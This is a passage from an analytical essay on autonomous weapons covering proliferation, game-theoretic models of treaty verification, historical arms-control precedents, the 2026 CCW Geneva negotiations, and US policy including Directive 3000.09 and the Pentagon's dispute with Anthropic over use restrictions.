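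People make such mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he allowed his men to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two of their own. Ramos thinks AI that pointed out contradictions between the reports might have prevented this. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

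Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean or high altitudes. That is reasonable, but the Patriot's mistakes happened in the sky. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same targets, decoys and time pressure, and count the errors of each. Machines might well make fewer errors in some settings, particularly when the soldiers are tired, but armed forces publish very little of the data that would show this.

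### From great powers to cartels

Autonomous weapons are also easier to copy than nuclear ones. They need no uranium or centrifuges, and their most important part is software, which a spy can steal over a network. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State had already used armed drones, and expected armed groups to settle for crude autonomous weapons, because a group that doesn't care whom it kills has less need for reliable target recognition.

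Mexico shows how quickly drones can spread. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian investigators have since looked into reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones, but those reports came after the rise in attacks, so they can't explain it. Kempkey and colleagues also stress that human skill, rather than AI, has spread so far.

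Larger powers can use small wars to test weapons. The Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone that can reportedly find and attack people without an operator, appeared in Libya's civil war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that governments and manufacturers rarely say whether anyone has used such a capability in combat. A successful test encourages other countries to buy similar weapons, which they can then try in later wars.

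Kempkey and colleagues worry that such wars could also draw in the great powers. They multiply the yearly number of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that diplomacy fails to relieve that pressure. Suppose ten new wars start each year, great powers back opposing sides in a fifth of them, a tenth of those create pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse nine out of ten of these cases. A great-power war would then occur every 50 years on average. If faster weapons meant diplomats could defuse only eight out of ten, one would occur every 25 years on average.

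These numbers are only an illustration, and Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the chances. They point out that no Cold War proxy conflict led to a direct war between the superpowers, partly because leaders usually had hours to decide and could restrain the forces they supported. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think that whether the faster competition in military AI makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

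### Pressure on AI research

Governments may try to slow the spread of autonomous weapons by controlling the research behind them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more export restrictions, military review of scientific papers and limits on whom researchers may work with. These restrictions could affect much civilian work, because much of the technology that lets a robot deliver a parcel also helps a drone find a tank. China already encourages its universities to share research with the armed forces.

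Part of this had already happened when the paper was written. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses. But that policy also concerns supercomputers and large AI models, so it can't be attributed to drones alone.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer controls on weapons research and military data to restrictions on ordinary hardware and AI models, which they think would damage research without stopping the weapons. The Russian Lancet, a one-way attack drone, supports their view. It tracks targets with a small computer from Nvidia, an American company, of a kind that hobbyists also use in robots.

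### Could cheap drones prevent an invasion?

The spread of cheap weapons may also protect small countries, since small drones have so far helped defenders more than attackers. If Taiwan or one of the Baltic states could afford enough of them to make an invasion look hopeless, its neighbour might never attempt one.

The war in Ukraine doesn't show whether small drones can deter an invasion, because Ukraine had few of them when Russia invaded in 2022. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. Small drones are hard for outsiders to count, so a country that wants to deter an invasion has to display some of them, which helps the enemy prepare.

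Surveillance drones might also help by deterring attacks. Lin-Greenberg describes a theory called "deterrence by detection", in which a country that sees its rival preparing to attack can move its own forces in time to persuade the rival to give up. But detection alone is not enough. In the winter of 2021–22, American intelligence agencies watched Russian troops gather around Ukraine and the US government announced what they saw, but Russia still invaded.

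## Why is weapon autonomy hard to limit by agreement?

No government wants its software to start a war by accident, so even rivals have some reason to agree on limits to autonomous weapons. In the two-state game, both states are better off if both limit autonomy. But each needs to know whether the other is complying, and it is very hard to tell from outside how autonomous a weapon is.

### The same drone with different software

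*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) and *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) both point out that inspecting a weapon would reveal little, because the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a human-controlled one may be a software setting.

Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's code to check that it is legal, but armed forces would probably refuse, because the code could also show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which supports a ban, calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option (ICRAC, 2018).

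Cold War inspectors faced a similar problem when the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They told the two apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. No instrument can distinguish software in this way. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but their methods don't yet give evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

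### How likely must a cheat be to get caught?

Suppose two states agree not to deploy autonomous weapons. As before, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each. A state that secretly cheats gets 4 if it goes undetected, but only 1 if its rival finds out and deploys too.

Let *q* be the chance of detection. Cheating then pays 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* on average, which is 4 − 3*q*. Restraint pays more when

3 > 4 − 3q, or q > 1/3

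A fairly weak inspection system could meet that standard. But if a secret lead is worth 10, cheating yields 10 − 9*q*, and restraint yields more only when *q* is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. If the lead is worth 100, *q* must be above about 98 percent. A government that believes Brose's prediction that the first to adapt will dominate should therefore demand much better verification than one that expects its rival to catch up in a year.

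Suppose each inspection has an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a cheat. Two inspections raise the overall chance of detection above one third, but it takes seven to raise it above seven ninths. If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest state 10 percent of the time, and the agreement then collapses and leaves that state with a payoff of 1, the average payoff from restraint falls to 2.8. The required chances of detection then rise to 40 and 80 percent.

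The calculation also assumes that a state caught cheating loses whatever it gained, but the state might win a battle before anyone discovers the cheating. If it would still end up with more than 3, it gains by cheating even when it is certain to get caught.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect the risk of exposure to outweigh the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of breaking a ban. That is plausible if the benefits are small, but officials who expect a decisive advantage would be much harder to convince that the risk isn't worth taking.

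### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect inspections, states would have to agree on what to look for. Weapons tend to become autonomous in small steps. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) reports that in 2017 the US Army planned to move from cable-controlled robots to wireless remote control, then to partly autonomous machines and finally to fully autonomous ones. It also describes drones that would attack at their own discretion only after losing contact with their operators. The same drone could therefore be remotely operated or autonomous, depending on whether the enemy jammed its communications.

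A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would cover the automatic guns that defend ships, so Altmann would exempt them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to stop only "the most unacceptable" autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. A state could agree not to let machines target humans and still build autonomous weapons that attack tanks.

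The underlying technology is mostly civilian, which makes it hard to ban outright. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare a military pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But states of that time did ban some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, without restricting chemistry. Civilian use is a bigger problem for enforcement, because it lets so many people build the weapon. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have made paintball turrets that fire by themselves, whereas a nuclear programme needs centrifuges that are hard to hide.

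Governments also don't know how much they would give up by agreeing to a ban. Armies have used few weapons that choose their own targets, so generals can't say whether going without them would be a minor inconvenience or lose them a war. This uncertainty might make a ban easier to accept in peacetime, since no army depends on these weapons yet. An army that is losing drones to jammers every day is likely to be less willing to accept one, because a drone that chooses its own targets can work without a radio link to its operator.

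### Gas, submarines and bombers

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. They find that a weapon's military value matters most, but that states have sometimes given up useful weapons.

Poison gas is the most instructive case because restraint failed in one world war and mostly held in the next. In 1899 the European powers banned projectiles that spread gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany argued that the attack was legal because a canister isn't a projectile. Germany had also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

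Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome. By 1939 the major powers knew this, and knew that an enemy with gas would reply in kind. They built up large stocks but hardly used them in battle, though Japan used some against China, which had none. The ban on gas was also simple enough for everyone to understand, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have raised many questions about where and how much.

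The rules for submarines were much harder to follow. A warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after warning it and making sure the crew would be safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Germany mostly kept to the rules at the start of the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram surfaced submarines. By 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. Governments restated the same rules in 1930 and 1936 but abandoned them again in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

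Limits on bombing also failed, partly by accident. An 1899 ban on dropping projectiles from balloons lasted five years. States renewed it in 1907, but Germany bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship early in the First World War. In 1939 Britain, France and Germany all promised President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians. Germany still bombed Warsaw, but it was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. On 24 August 1940, some German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany responded with the Blitz.

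The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held. Many armies could build these weapons, but none has fielded them. States adopted the ban under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the main talks on autonomous weapons now take place. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

### What made limits hold

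Scharre and Lamberth's conditions for success give the comparison below. The entries for autonomous weapons are a matter of judgement.

| Condition | Ban on blinding lasers | Rules for submarines | Ban on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies can do without the weapon | Yes, because dazzling is still legal | No | Unclear |
| The line is simple | Yes | No | Only if states agree on a definition |
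| Forces can obey in combat | Yes | Rarely | Yes, while their radio links work |
| Rivals would notice violations | Probably, from the injuries | Yes, from the sinkings | Often not |
| Only a few states have to agree | No | Yes | No |

The submarine rules failed even though only a handful of navies mattered and everyone could see the violations, while the laser ban has lasted three decades without inspectors. This fits the calculation above, since even a small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when a weapon offers little advantage.

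*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. It found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all, and it describes such agreements as fragile. But the 1925 ban on using gas and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restrained states for years without inspectors. Rivals could check compliance with the naval treaty themselves, because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Autonomy is much easier to hide, so formal inspection matters more, but states have largely stopped agreeing to it. The paper counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

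A treaty right to inspect may not achieve much either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand an inspection of a suspected site, but nobody has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Leaders could keep gas shells in central stores, so nobody was likely to use them without orders. Drone software is harder to control, because many Ukrainian brigades modify their own drones and a government can't easily promise what every workshop will install. The raid on London also shows that a single mistake can end restraint even when both enemies want it to continue. An autonomous drone that hit a school could have the same effect, long before investigators worked out whether a person had chosen the target.

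Autonomous weapons today seem more like poison gas in 1915 than in 1939, because their value is unknown and each side suspects the other of preparing to use them. A ban will become easier if they disappoint and much harder if they prove as useful as aircraft did. Even a successful ban can weaken when a threat grows. Scharre and Lamberth noted that Finland suggested in 2014 that it might leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia.

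### Limits on targets, numbers and range

One way around the problem of defining autonomy is to restrict what the weapons may attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is far less likely to stop being a lawful target than a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time a drone strikes.

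The proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger. The wording comes from the definition in the mine treaty, which already bans a simple device that kills whoever steps on it. Borrowing it is sensible, because Scharre and Lamberth find that new limits often succeed by building on old ones. But the draft that the expert group was considering in August 2026 contained neither of the ICRC's two rules.

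A rule limiting what autonomous weapons may target is simpler than one limiting how autonomous they may be, and it addresses the use that worries people most, attacks on humans. Compliance would still be difficult to verify, because software that can find a tank can be retrained to find a soldier. Armies would also give up a lot, because a weapon allowed to attack only vehicles would be of little use against the infantry assaults now common in Ukraine.

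Another approach is to restrict weapons by features that inspectors can see. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads, although both sides were mainly worried about nuclear ones. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could similarly ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed unmanned vehicles would be the easiest to check, but he wrote in 2024 that about 40 countries already owned armed drones and would not give them up soon.

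Ceilings on numbers are more realistic for large drones, which can be counted by satellite at airfields, than for FPV drones. The Washington treaty set such ceilings for navies, fixing British, American and Japanese tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3, and naval limits lasted 14 years, until Japan withdrew.

States could also regulate behaviour, for example by agreeing how closely an unmanned ship may approach another navy's vessels. Rivals could observe whether the ship kept its distance without knowing anything about its code. Such an agreement might prevent accidents in peacetime, but compliance wouldn't show what the ship would do once a war began.

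### Opening the records afterwards

Altmann accepts that nobody can prove in advance that a drone will never attack by itself. In 2013 he and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack.

Under this scheme, the operator's control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone separately records when it fired. The state keeps both records, but software immediately computes a short code called a hash from each. Changing even one bit of a record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash alone.

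The station also sends its hash to the drone immediately after the attack, which helps show that the two were in contact. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the organisation can ask for the original record of an attack and check that it produces the same hash.

This would catch a state that altered its records after a massacre. The organisation could also open some records at random. If 1 percent of the recorded attacks had happened without a person ordering them, a sample of 300 records would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But a state that broke the ban would have little reason to record those attacks. Investigators would have to learn about them some other way, perhaps from witnesses or from seeing a swarm too large for the number of operators available.

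One-way drones are another difficulty because they destroy their own records on impact. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before they hit, but a jammer could block the transmission. The station's record might then show that an operator chose a tank but not whether the drone switched targets after losing contact. Altmann says that researchers still need to study ways of cheating the system.

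Recording attacks on this scale is practical, since Ukrainian units already upload video of their hits to earn points. Giving hashes of those videos to a neutral body would be a small technical step, although a government at war might well refuse to let outsiders examine the originals.

### Wrecks, chips and whistleblowers

Kallenborn would look for evidence of autonomy on the battlefield. A drone that reacts faster than any person could is probably acting by itself, and so are hundreds of drones that adjust to events together. A crashed drone that could not receive commands must have flown without an operator. One with no chip suited to AI probably could not choose its own targets.

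These clues are not always conclusive. A drone flying a preprogrammed route also has no operator, but few people object to that. An AI chip is weak evidence that a drone picks its own targets, since a drone with terminal guidance may need one even if a person picks every target. Investigators can clear a drone that lacks such a chip, but fewer drones will lack one as terminal guidance spreads. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The evidence would usually arrive too late to stop an attack, though it could still support sanctions.

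Several recent proposals would build the checks into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and report what the chip was doing, or block forbidden uses. Rival countries could each build part of the device so that neither had to trust the other. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of the devices, perhaps one in a thousand.

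At that rate, a state that slipped in 1,000 doctored devices would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught at this stage. The chance would be about 33 percent with 400 devices and about 78 percent with 1,500. A smaller batch could easily get through, so Aarne and Petrie would add several other layers of defence, including factory cameras and chip tracking.

The scheme could help reveal a large secret effort to train a military AI model. It would be much less useful for spotting an autonomous drone, because it concentrates on the most powerful chips and a drone can aim with a small, cheap one. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could still get small amounts of unmonitored computing power.

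*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys related ideas, including chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. It cites researchers who call this kind of remote enforcement "highly speculative". Existing chip security is designed mainly for commercial data centres and is still some way from resisting a government that has the chip in its own laboratory, as an army would with the chips in its own drones.

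Inspectors may learn more from people than from hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, because they can answer broad questions that a technical test can't. AI might also review secret code and report only whether it follows the rules, if both sides could trust the AI. Checking how a model behaves in use is harder. Whistleblowers would probably be most useful against a large programme, which needs engineers, testers and trained crews, and less likely to expose a frontline workshop that modified a few drones overnight.

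### Promises without a treaty

Rivals who can't agree on limits can still reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures rely on openness and cooperation instead of caps on weapons. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and details of their remotely operated weapons and invite observers to military exercises. Even without a ban, a trusted third party could hold hashes of attack records. A government accused of letting a drone choose its victims could then release its video of the attack and prove that nobody had altered it since. These measures wouldn't stop a state from deploying autonomous weapons, but they could prevent a false accusation from starting a crisis.

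A government can also restrain itself without waiting for others. In 1972 the United States renounced the use of the environment as a weapon, and five years later a treaty banned it. In 2022 the United States promised to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites, hoping that others would follow. During the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonets after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught carrying them.

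Germany lost very little by giving up a bayonet. Promises about a more valuable weapon are harder to believe, as Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. One method is to make a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. In the game above, a state that breaks such a promise gets 4 minus the damage to its reputation, so the promise is believable only if the damage exceeds 1. If the lead is worth 10 instead of 4, the damage has to exceed 7. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A later government may also have different intentions.

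Patell and Guest are more hopeful about agreement when rivals doubt that a lead could give one country lasting control over all the others, because they then need less reassurance. This is encouraging for limits on autonomous drones, because few people expect drones to give any country such control.

The strongest promise a government could make would be to build drones that physically can't fire without a signal from an operator, and to let its rivals take one apart to check. But an enemy could then stop the drones from firing by jamming that signal.

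## What have states done when asked to accept limits?

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013 without adopting a binding rule. That year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told their chairperson to convene experts, according to Just Security. In 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met almost every year since. In 2019 the group endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons, but the principles created no new obligations. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. That December the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution stressing the urgency of the problem, but its resolutions aren't binding.

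Supporters of a treaty put their hopes in the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The parties hold these conferences only about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

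### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of states still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed.

| When | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty had lost |
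|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on what states would do and what would come of it |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
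| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Any presumption that the result would be a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A decision on whether the instrument would bind anyone |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions |

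When states agree to "elaborate" an instrument rather than negotiate a protocol, they commit to working on a text without saying that they intend to produce a treaty. The text may turn out to be a list of recommendations. According to Jurist, the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW's parties would have to approve a protocol by consensus, so any state that dislikes the draft could block it at that stage.

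The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down". The result justifies a little optimism, because the experts now have a deadline and an instruction to draft something.

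### One objection is enough

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. If each party independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, the text would pass 28 percent of the time. Governments influence one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why texts in a consensus body tend to become weaker.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the CCW, they are just over three quarters of its membership. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) describes nearly 100 countries as backing talks on a binding ban, a stronger position than being open to negotiations. The campaigners' count gives a fair idea of how isolated the opponents were, but not of how many states would sign a particular treaty.

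Some defend the consensus rule because a treaty without the main military powers would not cover most of the world's advanced weapons. States adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995.

Russia could have avoided new obligations without using its veto, because a protocol to the CCW binds only the states that accept it. It could also have negotiated for two years and then vetoed the result. Its refusal to negotiate at all suggests that it thought the talks themselves might harm it. They would have produced a draft that other states could adopt elsewhere, and a ban can embarrass countries that never signed it. A more mundane explanation, which delegates told each other in the corridors, is that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

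It is harder to judge how much the United States contributed. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and writes that both gradually weakened the text during the week, but the last-hour objections he describes are Russia's. He is also not neutral, because his newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who blamed "military powers" in the plural. The United States had no need to refuse openly as long as Russia was willing to do so.

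### Who resists, and what they would give up

If rivalry explains resistance to limits, the states with the most to gain from autonomous weapons should resist them most. The table lists each government's position beside its military situation. The American and Russian positions come from Jurist's report on the conference, while most of the others come from earlier rounds of the talks.

| State | Position and stated reason | Military situation |
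|---|---|---|
| Russia | Refuses to negotiate, because existing law already covers these weapons | At war, with millions of drones on a heavily jammed front |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms to a treaty | Preparing for a war with China across the Pacific |
| Israel | Opposes new binding rules, and argues that autonomy could make attacks more accurate | Small population, frequent wars, and a maker of autonomous weapons since the 1990s |
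| India | Considers a treaty premature, and wants the subject to stay in the CCW | Disputed borders with both China and Pakistan |
| China | Has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but not on developing them | The world's largest drone industry |
| Ukraine | A minister has called fully autonomous drones a "logical and inevitable next step" | Short of soldiers, and losing drones to jamming every day |
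| The seven sponsors | Want a binding protocol, because the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets | No likely invader, and in Panama's case no army |

Russia, the United States and Israel fit the prediction well. In a 2024 paper, Russia told the expert group that it had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that some senior American officials have said they may have to build them if competitors do. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma reasons the same way. The seven sponsors also fit, since they would give up weapons they are unlikely to need.

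China says it supports a ban even though it has a great deal to gain from these weapons, but its 2018 proposal defined them so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. The definition covered only weapons that cannot be stopped once started and that can learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect. Military commanders would have little reason to want such a weapon. A ban on those terms would place almost no limits on China, while letting it criticise the United States for opposing one.

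India, along with Russia, was one of the four states that voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. Yet China is well ahead of India in drones, so India would be safer under a ban that reliably held China back. India may doubt that any ban would do so. It may also expect new rules on autonomy to favour the early leaders, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. India has refused for decades to join that treaty, which allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons that everyone else must give up.

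Pakistan is the worst fit for the idea that states with military rivals oppose limits. It has armed drones and a larger, richer rival in India, but it has called for a ban since 2013. On the second day in Geneva, its delegation said the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". A weaker state can gain from a limit that restrains its stronger rival, even if it would like the weapons itself. Pakistan and India disagree about a ban although each has the other as a rival, so having a rival can't by itself explain a government's position.

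Mexico and Israel both fight armed groups that use drones and would never sign a treaty. That gives both governments an obvious reason to keep their own options open. Israel has done so, but Mexico is asking for a ban.

Ukraine probably has more immediate use for autonomous weapons than any other country, and Mykhailo Fedorov was frank about this in his 2023 remark in the table. But Løvold does not mention Ukraine among the states that weakened the text. Ukraine depends on European help, and some of its European supporters want a treaty. Belgium, for example, has promised it F-16s and is one of the seven sponsors. Ukraine could also let Russia object, since Russia's veto protected both countries' drones.

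The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then voted against the one in 2025. Military need can't easily explain the change, because China did not become much more dangerous between the last two votes. The United States did, however, get a new president in that time.

This evidence does not show whether the resisting governments are pursuing the weapons only because their rivals might, or would want them anyway. Their response to an offer of a reliable ban would show which, but nobody in Geneva was offering one. States were deciding whether to begin talks, with no inspection system proposed, and both kinds of government had reason to be wary. Russia's objection to even the words "prohibitions and restrictions" is mild evidence that it wants the weapons whatever others do.

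### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States has also imposed limits on itself. The strictest steps in Directive 3000.09 are two rounds of approval by senior officials. To pass, a weapon's sponsors must show that it works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for instructions. Lawyers must also review it. When a military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process but not the legal review.

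The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. The standard doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so a commander who understands a weapon and sends it to a suitable place may have exercised enough judgment before it takes off.

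Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the review. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this interpretation.

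On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline and required yearly reviews after that. The new version must be consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and so treats their behaviour as a reason to deploy faster.

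The memorandum does not call the directive an unnecessary barrier. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it calls for "rigorous" testing. But it never mentions human judgment, and its discussion of accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. A revision could follow this order faithfully and keep nearly all the existing safeguards, or it could drop one of the two approvals.

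Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later. In the letter, which Senator Gallego's office (2026) released, he warned that hastily fielded autonomous weapons could kill American troops or civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then close the bases, including airfields the United States would need in a war. Gallego thought an enemy might therefore deliberately trick an American weapon into causing such an accident. His argument is unusual in this debate because it is about American power rather than ethics.

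Some analysts want to broaden the revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor reports and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if a person or a simple missile carries out the attack. Under the current wording, a military could keep every drone semi-autonomous while its operators approve software-generated target lists that nobody has time to check.

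The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Three months later the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 version remains the only public statement of the rules. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and some of the new policy may stay secret.

### An attempt to make it law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defense policy bill. If the bill becomes law, only Congress could change that wording, whereas a defense secretary can rewrite a directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it.

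The draft is more specific than the directive about what the phrase means. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. The military would have to keep records of how each system selects its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The existing review process would become law. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

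Taken literally, the requirement for intervention and manual control would be hard to meet for the weapons that jamming makes most attractive, because nobody can take over a drone that has lost its radio link. The Pentagon could argue that a drone meets the standard if it turns back or shuts itself down after a set time. The requirement's effect would depend largely on whether officials accepted that argument.

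The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would create a robotics command much like the one Hegseth wants. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The committee's text was one chamber's opening position and has no force unless both houses pass it and the president signs it. According to Vincent, the administration's planners are still due to discuss the new command's powers with Congress by 31 December.

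### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The most public fight over limits in 2026 was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* dates Claude's use in federal contracts to 2024 and Anthropic's first direct contract with the Pentagon to 2025. The company's terms ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

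The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered that suppliers let the military use their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run a weapon without a person in control. The Pentagon argued that elected governments and their commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a company should not be able to overrule them through a contract.

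On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. It then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally reserve for firms from hostile countries. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude on military work. The company's lawyer later told a court that the Pentagon could have bought another model if it disliked the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

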